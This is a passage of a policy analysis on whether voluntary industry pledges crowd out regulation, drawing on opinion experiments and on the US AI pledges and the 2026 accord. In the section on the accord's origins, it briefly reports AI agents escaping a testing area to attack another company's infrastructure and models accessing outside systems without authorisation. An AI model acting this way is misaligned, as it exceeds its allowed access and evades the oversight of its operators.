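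Malhotra (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people how much they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then told them about a voluntary programme that companies might adopt and asked about the rule again. The programme was either deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either every company in the industry joined it or only half did.

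The number of companies that joined mattered more than what they promised. In simulations, the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. This fell to 4% when the whole industry joined a deep programme and to 16% when it joined a shallow one. Programmes that half the industry joined made only a slight difference. Malhotra suggests that people may see a voluntary programme as a true substitute for a law only when it covers every company. He concludes that greenwashing may work when the whole industry takes part.

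These percentages measure how often one side wins, which can change a lot when opinion changes only a little. Suppose support for a ban averages 52% and varies from case to case with a standard deviation of four points. Supporters then have a majority about 69% of the time. That drops to 16% of the time if average support falls by six points, and to 4% if it falls by nine. The 52% and the four points are invented, but they show that a single-digit shift could produce results like Malhotra's when the two sides start out nearly level.

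The researchers also softened their claim about how many companies must join a pledge. In the 2017 working paper, they reported an effect "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published version, they say the effect was strongest when all companies joined. So a pledge with a few holdouts may still reduce support for a law, though probably by less.

### A failed replication

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) repeated part of this experiment in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* and found almost no effect. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because they had produced the largest effect in the original study. In the full sample, telling people that the whole industry had acted did not detectably change their support for regulation. Among those who passed a check on whether the experiment had worked as intended, support fell by less than two points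 out of 100, a marginally significant drop. Kim had been a research assistant on the original study, so she is unlikely to have misunderstood it.

In one study, Kim and colleagues told some people about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and told some that the company supported or opposed a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges made Coca-Cola seem more moral and more credible, but they had no significant effect on support for the law and didn't make the company more persuasive for or against it. A larger project, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the US population, included a repeat of the study.

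Kim and colleagues designed the other study, about Walmart and neonicotinoids, to make opinions as easy to move as possible. They chose a subject that few people had firm views on, added an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone some arguments against regulation. Support for regulation was about three points out of 100 higher among people who read about Walmart's efforts than among people who didn't, and it rose about five points when the same people answered before and after reading about them.

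Kim and colleagues think the effect was small because two reactions offset each other. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to believe that the problem was already being fixed, and people who believed this supported regulation less. Those who read about the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with more support. If that is right, a pledge could have a small effect overall but a large one on people who have only one of these reactions.

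This is a serious problem for the coverage finding, at least among the general public. It matters less for the activists and officials who campaign for bills and draft them. Kim and colleagues didn't survey either group, so the original result for them is neither confirmed nor refuted.

### When the law would copy the promise

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies that tested whether company announcements reduce or increase support for legislation. A company's switch to cage-free eggs, for example, might lead people to think the private sector is handling the problem and no law is needed, or it might draw their attention to caged hens and convince them that a law is needed. Dana and Nadler found that company announcements can increase support for legislation, but that the effect depends on people's politics. Kim and colleagues describe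 an earlier study, apparently this one, as finding a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives.

That pattern makes some sense, because a voter who dislikes regulation as bad for business has less to object to when a business has already adopted the practice. A company's promise may also make the practice look normal and affordable, which is roughly what defenders of AI pledges hope for.

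The two lines of research also asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the company's own practice compulsory, while Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programme, such as a packaging ban when companies had offered recycled content. So a pledge might increase support for a law that copies it and reduce support for a stricter one. In AI, a promise to hire auditors could raise support for compulsory audits and lower it for a licensing system. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though. Kim and colleagues asked about three rules, from a labelling requirement to a complete ban, and found that support for regulation rose overall.

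### Feeling that enough has been done

Some of the clearest evidence of crowding out comes from studies of people's own voluntary efforts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, asked about 12,000 people in Japan whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them also got a checklist to mark the ways they had saved energy. Those with the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support* (2017).

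Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. But people who ticked a box saying they thought recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax. This effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment, the people a campaign for a law would normally rely on.

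Filling in the checklist also made people more likely to say that protecting the environment shouldn't be a top national priority. Most polls on AI measure whether people support a rule, so they would miss a similar change in people who still support a law in principle but no longer care whether it passes.

*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy* (2022) describes a similar effect in agriculture, where researchers prompted people to think about cheap ways to reduce emissions before asking them about national policy. A company's pledge differs from these cases because people may feel they have done their share after turning down the air conditioning, but are unlikely to feel that way after reading that OpenAI has promised to test its models.

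### An easy alternative to a carbon tax

A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding anything or charging them for it. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fordham University tested whether offering a nudge reduces support for a tax. The tax was $40 per ton of carbon, and the nudge was to enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default. Participants could choose both the tax and the nudge.

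| What people considered | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| The same, with the costs of the tax stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Tax, costs stressed, and a nudge to save for retirement | 44% | 44% |
| Tax first, or green energy nudge first | 61% | 43% |
| The same, among public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |

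The retirement nudge left support for the tax unchanged, which suggests that people wanted the tax less when something else seemed to deal with the same problem, and weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. A repeat of the first experiment, with 800 people, found smaller drops in support of about eight points, which could have been chance.

Among the people studied, the policy graduates are the closest to legislators. More than half held or had held positions in which they influenced public policy, and the effect was significant in that group too. Expertise evidently doesn't prevent this mistake. On average, these graduates rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

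The last experiment tested what removes the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It was 72% when the researchers added that the nudge would make only a small difference to total emissions, and 73% when they instead pointed out that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at about 80% throughout, so people could support a modest measure without thinking it would solve the problem.

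If AI pledges work the same way, governments could reduce crowding out with little effort by saying which risks a pledge leaves uncovered whenever they announce one. Politicians who have just secured a pledge are unlikely to point out its gaps, but journalists and opponents could.

### Whether people believe the promise

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a nationally representative experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland, as the country was heading for a referendum on whether to regulate how Swiss companies behave in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Telling people about voluntary business initiatives reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

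An empty pledge may do little harm, because people who don't believe it are less likely to stop wanting a law. Improving a pledge can therefore increase crowding out. External auditors and published results would make an AI pledge more believable, and so more likely to satisfy people who would otherwise want a law. Whether the public loses by this depends on how much extra protection the better pledge gives.

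The Swiss result seems to conflict somewhat with Malhotra's finding that shallow programmes work nearly as well as deep ones. Both could hold if people judge a promise more by whether they expect companies to keep it than by how much it demands. A promise that every company will use 30% recycled plastic is quite believable, partly because it is easy to keep. If people do judge promises this way, the most effective way to prevent a law would be a modest pledge that every company joins and somebody checks.

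In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between pairs of voluntary schemes on pesticides or on the climate effects of finance. People preferred schemes with transparency, monitoring, and new legislation if the voluntary measures failed. Including that provision for legislation would maintain the threat that, in the economic models, gives companies a reason to keep their promises.

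There was less sign of crowding out before a real vote. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, gave some of 2,051 people the opportunity to invest in a climate-conscious fund. The opportunity didn't reduce their support for climate regulation, and actual votes and investments across Switzerland were consistent with that result. People about to vote have probably heard the arguments many times, so one more piece of information makes less difference to them than to someone answering a question about neonicotinoids for the first time.

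### What the public wants for AI

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether telling people about an AI pledge changes their support for an AI law. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell a random half of their sample about the 2026 accord, then ask everyone whether they support a law that copies it, whether they support a stricter one, and how much each law matters to them. The experiment would be more useful if it included legislators' staff, though that would be harder to do.

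The closest experiment is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,029 in the United Kingdom. They showed people pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked which one they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

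People in both the US and the UK preferred government authority to company self-regulation, but across all seven countries this preference was weak. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it put governments in charge. For AI in the workplace, they showed no clear preference between government and company control. People also rated the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale. Many apparently see company self-regulation as an acceptable second best, so a pledge might satisfy them.

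Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, the UK and the US, and was not significantly associated with trust in technology firms. This counts against a simple version of the critics' argument, in which pledges make people trust companies and that trust makes them stop wanting laws. The Coca-Cola experiment also counts against it, since the pledges improved the company's reputation but did not change support for the law.

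American polls show a much stronger preference for compulsory rules than for voluntary ones. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 65% preferred required review of advanced models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Government-led standards were preferred by 62%, and company-led ones by 24%. Asked to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation.

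The wording probably contributed to that last result. The standards were meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility on users, which few people would want for any dangerous product. The choice between required and voluntary review is fairer and more relevant to pledges. But respondents still chose between the two in the abstract, whereas a legislator usually has to decide whether a law is worth passing when a pledge already exists. The institute tried eight wordings of its questions on federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, so a difference of several points between two polls may be due entirely to wording.

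These results differ from Lundgren and Tallberg's mostly because the methods differ. A poll that asks only who should be in charge shows which option people prefer. An experiment that varies three things at once also shows how much people care about who is in charge compared with the other two. Most Americans may prefer a law to a pledge without caring enough to punish a politician who settles for the pledge.

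### Before and after a pledge

The month after companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023, the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about them. Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reports that most people supported the commitments and that most also wanted to turn them into law. People trusted neither companies to develop AI responsibly nor the federal government to regulate it.

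The July 2023 pledge clearly didn't persuade most Americans that a law was unnecessary, but it could still have reduced the number who wanted one. Testing this would require polls that used the same question before and after the pledge, and no such pair seems to exist for this pledge or any later one. Two polls from June 2026 could serve as a baseline for that September's accord, one from the AI Policy Institute and the other Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June about requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems.

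Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes an earlier AI Policy Institute poll in which 73% wanted mandatory safety measures and 7% wanted no regulation. The June 2026 figures were 78% and 8%, but the difference may not reflect a small rise in support for rules, because the two polls were not designed to be compared. The earlier question also included approval by a government board before release, and some people may have rejected the proposal because of this stricter requirement.

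Even accurate polls taken before and after a pledge would show only how support for a law changed, not whether the pledge changed it. Suppose support rises from 65% to 67%, but a frightening accident in the same month would have raised it to 73% without the pledge. The pledge then lowered support by six points, even though the polls show a rise. If support instead falls because the news has moved on to something else, it is just as easy to blame the pledge by mistake. Companies and governments also tend to announce pledges when people are worried about AI, and worry that has just peaked usually declines by itself.

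Two polls the size of the AI Policy Institute's would also usually fail to detect an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found for Walmart. The institute's poll has a margin of error of 4.2 points, so the difference between two like it has a margin of about six. Detecting a three-point change reliably would take about 4,000 people in each poll.

Comparing people who have heard of a pledge with people who haven't doesn't show whether the pledge lowered support for a law, because people who follow AI news differ in many other ways. Lundgren and Tallberg found, for instance, that people who know more about AI support regulating it more.

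### How far the results apply to AI

Experiments probably overstate the direct effect of a pledge on the general public. Everyone in the treatment group reads about the voluntary programme, whereas most voters have probably never heard of the Seoul commitments. If a pledge lowers support by ten points among people who know about it, and one voter in five does, total support falls by two points. The overstatement doesn't apply to officials and activists who work on AI policy, since they will certainly know about a pledge.

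Public support for AI rules may also start higher than support for a packaging ban. In the invented example, supporters kept a majority in only 4% of cases when support fell nine points from 52%, but they would keep one in 93% of cases if it fell by the same amount from 65%.

A carbon tax costs voters money, and the nudge experiments suggest that people favor an easy alternative partly for that reason. An AI safety law would not obviously cost most voters money, so they have less reason to want an excuse to avoid it. But legislators would have to spend time and effort on the law and argue with lobbyists, so they might welcome an alternative as much as the respondents welcomed the nudge.

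AI also has fewer important companies than most industries, so a pledge can easily appear to cover all of them. If the coverage finding is right, this kind of pledge reduces demand for a law the most. However, the companies at a White House ceremony do not necessarily include every company that can build a dangerous model, and the law may have been meant for a developer that stayed away. Opponents of the pledge can make this obvious objection, but respondents in most of these experiments never heard it.

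Officials who can't judge a testing protocol can still count the companies that have signed a pledge, and they may rely on such cues more than they should. A majority of local US policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 supported government oversight of AI, but many said they felt poorly informed about it. On the other hand, a pledge can show regulators what companies are able to do. Dana and Nadler mention research in which regulators demand more of firms that have signalled their green credentials.

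Majority public support does not always produce a law. The Swiss referendum that Kolcava and colleagues studied took place on 29 November 2020. economiesuisse's *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020) reports that 50.7% of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because it won a majority in only eight of the 26 cantons. A counter-proposal from the government and parliament, which the business federation preferred, took effect instead. A voluntary programme that moved opinion by one point could have changed the result of the popular vote, but it would not have changed the law.

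In the United States, a pledge could leave a large majority in favour of a law but still matter by changing the minds of a few people who control whether it gets a vote. It might also make inaction safer for them. In their study of voluntary schemes, Kolcava and colleagues found that people held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when companies and other outside groups had helped make it.

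## The United States Congress and the White House pledges, 2023 to 2026

Two presidents obtained safety pledges from AI companies between 2023 and 2026, while Congress passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. The pledges crowded out a federal law only if they changed the actions of some of the few people who decide whether an AI bill becomes law. The Speaker controls what reaches the House floor, 41 senators can block most bills in the Senate, and the president can veto what Congress passes.

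### The July 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the first pledges to the Biden White House on 21 July 2023. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour before release. They also agreed to protect the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and to publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. The pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful than the models then on the market, such as GPT-4. Eight more companies signed in September, and TechTarget reports that Apple joined a year after the first group.

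The companies promised to keep these commitments until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. This makes the pledge a stopgap until a law replaces it, and a company that signed it could hardly argue that it made regulation unnecessary. But the clause has no end date, so the pledge continues if Congress never acts, and a legislator who is in no hurry can point to it year after year. Tech Policy Press warned at the time that legislation might take a long while in the United States.

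A law would also have had to settle questions that the companies avoided. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the commitments did not cover how a company should decide whether to release a model or let anyone download and modify it. Meta had released some of its most advanced models for download, while most of the other companies were more reluctant to do so. Legislators who treated the pledge as sufficient would have left the companies to settle that disagreement.

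The commitments had no penalties of their own, but a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deception. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* pointed to this power and predicted that the companies' test records would give the agency evidence. Compliance varied a lot between companies, so the agency would have had something to investigate. The prospect of FTC enforcement may have made a new law seem slightly less urgent, because an existing law already covered the worst cases.

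### An order in place of a statute

The politicians who welcomed the commitments mostly treated them as a first step. When the White House announced them, it said it was also drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system run by an independent body, which was much stricter than the pledge. Schumer held a series of closed meetings with executives and researchers that autumn. The following May he and three other senators published a roadmap that left the writing of bills to Senate committees, but none of these efforts produced a safety statute.

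Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The companies had promised in July to do safety tests, and the order required developers of models above a very high threshold of computing power to report the results to the government. These developers also had to tell the government about their training runs.

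The pledge did not stop Biden from regulating, and it may have made his order easier to defend, since he was partly asking companies for things they had already agreed to do. But a president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

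This suggests how the 2023 pledge could have done delayed harm. If the pledge and the order together persuaded some legislators in 2023 and 2024 that somebody was dealing with the problem, the harm would have appeared only in 2025, when the order was gone and Congress was less interested in regulating.

There is little evidence that the White House pledge crowded out regulation in Congress. When companies made the pledge in July 2023, Republicans controlled the House, Democrats controlled the Senate, and no safety bill was close to a floor vote. The Hawley-Blumenthal licensing plan came after the pledge, so the pledge hadn't kept strict proposals off the agenda. Opponents of licensing also had arguments about innovation and competition with China that didn't depend on any pledge.

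Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, reverse the causation. They think the White House negotiated the pledge because it wanted federal rules on AI and there were none. They call the agreement "anything but voluntary" and suppose that officials offered concessions to companies that signed and may have threatened any that refused. The threats are a guess, but the rest of the explanation is plausible. If governments seek pledges mainly when they can't pass laws, pledges will coincide with a lack of laws even if no pledge has ever stopped one.

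### Overriding the states

With Congress deadlocked, states began to legislate on AI, and much of the debate in Washington turned to whether they should be allowed to. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and had officials look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered burdensome. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so overriding all state AI laws still required an act of Congress. The White House asked Congress for an override in its March 2026 framework, and a House draft in June proposed one lasting three years. Congress had still not passed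 an override when the six companies signed their accord that September.

An override combined with a voluntary federal standard would be the strongest form of substitution, because it stops state legislatures from acting, while an ordinary pledge only makes them less likely to act. Suppose Congress has a 10% chance of passing a safety law over some period, ten large states have a 20% chance each, and, for simplicity, all decide independently. The chance that at least one of them passes a law is about 90%. If a pledge cuts each legislature's chance by a quarter, to 7.5% for Congress and 15% for each state, the chance of at least one law is still about 82%. Adding an override leaves only Congress able to act, and the chance falls to 7.5%.

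One state's law can matter a great deal because a company is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for California. Companies therefore care a lot about state bills, and a federal override of state laws would help them more than having sympathetic members of Congress.

The pledge and the override would also help each other politically. The 2025 Senate vote suggests that an override is hard to pass if it puts nothing in place of state laws. Its sponsors would have an easier time if they could point to a national standard, even a voluntary one. Once the override was in force, however, the companies would have less reason to keep their promises, because it would remove most of the threat that enforces pledges in Glachant's model.

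If Congress replaced state laws with binding federal rules, companies would still have legal obligations. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, saw the administration's approach as leaning away from binding rules. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he warned that without further action "accountability is voluntary".

A three-year limit makes an override less drastic, since states could legislate again when it ended. But three years is a long time in AI. The first White House commitments came only three years and two months before the accord of September 2026.

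### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary testing framework, weeks after phone calls had stopped the order planned for May. Companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

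Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the same pattern in June. The administration had rescinded Biden's requirements and made opposition to regulation central to its AI policy, yet it was shaping the industry through voluntary frameworks and interventions in individual companies, with few published standards. Beier and MacCarthy call the export-control power a "kill switch". They argue that a new federal law would achieve little if the administration kept that power, because officials could ignore the law and send a company an enforcement letter instead.

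A company that refuses to join this framework could therefore lose the right to sell a model within days. In Glachant's terms, that is a much more immediate punishment than a law that might pass in a few years, so the framework may get better compliance than an ordinary pledge. But a company can't look up what it must do to avoid this punishment, and outsiders can't check whether it has complied. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

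The episode also suggests another reason why there may be no statute. An administration that can already stop a release gains little from a law granting the same power, and such a law would probably also limit when it could use that power. If this influenced the White House, its own discretion was crowding out legislation, and the companies' pledges had little to do with it.

### How the 2026 accord came about

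By September 2026, public pressure for action was much greater than in 2023. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing area and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) recounts. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident too. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Midterm elections were due on 3 November.

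The idea for a pledge came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported this, citing a source familiar with the matter. The two men had sat next to each other the week before at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Huang helped gather support. Five people confirmed the account to Politico, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

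So the person who decided what the House voted on was involved from the beginning. The accord therefore fits badly with the economic models in which an official presses reluctant companies to do more. The White House organised the 2023 pledge and brought the companies in, whereas in 2026 a company drafted the terms and the officials it dealt with already preferred self-regulation. The 2026 case is closer to Hansen's model of a biased regulator, although a conversation about an industry pledge doesn't by itself show that either man wanted to head off a bill.

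On the morning of the lunch, 29 September, Johnson told CNBC that he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary. Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'* (2026) quotes him saying that the companies "see the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to reassure investors, consumers and the public. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, reported that the pact was already raising questions about enforcement before its text came out.

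Investors were a concern for AI companies that week. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Both would have had reason to sign something reassuring even with no prospect of legislation from Congress.

### What the six companies promised

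Trump signed the document alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the text itself is titled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. That same day he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and he also asked Congress to write the new term into law. The document is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

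Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and include making sure that models do not hack into other systems.
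2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that problems get fixed.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, and the design is sensible. But unlike the AI companies, banks also have government supervisors who set minimum standards and can inspect the results. The AI companies' auditors are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designed a monitoring system to catch half of its models' attempts to break into outside systems, and the system did catch half, an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended.

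Wheeler (2026) makes roughly this objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, pointing out that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update their standards and best practices, which could produce a stricter common test of what is adequate, but they didn't say when they would have one.

The accord has no penalties, and it had no deadlines until the companies set one for hiring auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". When asked about enforcement, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the FTC, whose powers had given the 2023 promises some legal force. The omission doesn't change the FTC's powers, but a company might reasonably conclude that he wasn't eager to see them used.

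Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex. He presumably meant this as an argument against government inspectors, but it applies equally to the external auditors the companies had just promised to hire.

Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. If Malhotra's finding about coverage applies here, the lack of two such prominent signatories should make the accord a less convincing substitute for a law.

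### What the accord leaves open about legislation

The 2026 accord's sentence about codifying "these steps" ties the pledges to legislation less closely than the 2023 clause, which treated regulation as the expected outcome. In the accord, the companies allowed only that a law might follow, and said they would take the steps whether or not one required them. They named no date or event that should lead to a law, and they didn't offer to support one.

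Codifying "these steps" would require companies to keep internal controls, hire an auditor and report to a board committee. A law that let the government block a dangerous model, or required the auditor to report to a public agency, would go beyond what the companies accepted. Congress could also codify the four layers and override stricter state laws in the same bill. The companies could then correctly say that Congress had turned their pledge into law, even though some states would have less regulation than before.

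On the other hand, signing the accord makes it harder for the companies to fight a bill that contains only the four layers, because each has said in writing that these controls and audits are critical to a safe future. A senator could read that statement back to any executive who told a committee that compulsory audits would be too expensive.

### The case for signing anyway

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". Londono likewise treats it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. Their position is stronger if the alternative was nothing, because a company that hires a competent auditor in December 2026 may discover a serious fault years before Congress could have required it to look. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency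 instead of to the company's leaders.

Khanna's change would cost the companies little extra in auditing fees, because the same people would do the same work, but it would change who could act on bad findings. If an auditor finds, a week before a profitable launch, that a model can evade its controls, the board committee has to choose between the auditor's advice and the company's revenue. Under the accord, nobody outside the company has to know about that choice. A federal agency would not have the same financial interest, though under this administration it might have political ones.

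David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problems. Safety advocates replied, according to The News International, that such laws apply only after the damage is done. The threat of punishment can be a good incentive to prevent ordinary harms, but it works badly for a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay for it.

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said the government seemed to be "listening to concerns" at the meeting without giving up its view that regulation inhibits innovation. That probably describes the accord's political purpose well. It let Trump respond to a run of alarming incidents five weeks before an election without changing his position on legislation.

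### Bills before and after the accord

Members of Congress proposed AI safety laws throughout this period. Hawley and Blumenthal followed their 2023 licensing plan with a bill in September 2025 that would have made developers of advanced models submit to a Department of Energy testing programme. They were still pushing for binding rules in 2026. Other federal proposals that year included the FRONTIER Act and a framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. When the companies signed the accord, its main elements, internal controls and outside audits, were already in federal and state drafts, and California had passed a law on audit standards earlier that month.

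One would expect the overlap whether the companies wanted to head off these bills or had adopted the most widely accepted ideas available. The order of events in the autumn of 2026 is better evidence of whether the accord made a difference.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Johnson says that Congress will not take the lead on AI safety |
| 15 September | Roll Call reports that agreement in Congress is elusive, with Trump opposed to regulation |
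| The week before the accord | Zuckerberg and Johnson talk at the state dinner |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord, and Johnson offers no legislation |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of both houses of Congress |
| November | House members make plans for AI legislation |

The first two entries come from Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

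### Was there a federal law to crowd out?

Before the pledge, a law was unlikely in the short run. Speaker Johnson had said more than two weeks earlier that Congress wouldn't lead, and the president opposed regulation. Overriding his veto would have taken two-thirds of both houses. Johnson's warning on 13 September was against an "emergency moratorium", which left room in principle for a milder law, but nothing suggests he was about to bring one to the floor.

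The pressure was real, however, and Johnson's remark about the handwriting on the wall implies that he thought the companies felt it. The Republicans could lose the coming election, so companies may have been more worried about the Congress of 2027 than the one then sitting. A law was very unlikely to pass in 2026 but noticeably more likely to pass over the following two years.

Those who blocked a law pointed to the pledge to some extent. On the morning of the signing, Johnson said voluntary safeguards would "put us in the right place", and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summed up his position that evening as a promise of "steady hands" and no legislation. He also predicted the gathering would be remembered as one of the most historic ever held (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026, published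 by his office). Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

But Johnson also gave reasons unrelated to the accord. He told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and that consensus was elusive. Congress's earlier delay had thus become a reason to wait longer. Johnson had ruled out congressional leadership before the pledge existed, so his enthusiasm for the pledge is weak evidence that it changed his mind. He seems instead to have welcomed it as a justification for a decision he had already made.

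None of the bills had become law by early December. Work on them continued, as the House plans in November show, and so did the political pressure. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to an analysis in Transformer, AI decided few races, but strong legislation had become much more likely.

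The accord seems to have crowded out very little federal regulation in 2026, because Trump and the Republican leaders were already blocking such regulation. Suppose a federal safety law had a 2% chance of passing by the end of the year and the accord halved that chance. By the formula given earlier, the public would be worse off only if the law were worth more than 99 times as much as the accord. That could be true if the law would prevent a catastrophe and the accord would not, but it is a demanding condition.

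The same formula gives a result less favorable to the accord for 2027 and 2028. If a law has a 20% chance of passing in those years without the accord and a 15% chance with it, the public is worse off with the accord whenever the law is worth more than 17 times as much. These percentages are guesses, but the midterms did make a law more likely after the companies had signed.

The new majority removes one obstacle, since Johnson will no longer control the House floor. Trump can still veto a bill, and he may well cite the accord if he does. But he opposed regulation long before September 2026, so his citing it would be poor evidence of crowding out. It would be much better evidence if a Republican senator who supported compulsory audits before the accord voted against them in 2027 because the companies were already hiring auditors.

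## Pledges and promised laws in Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union

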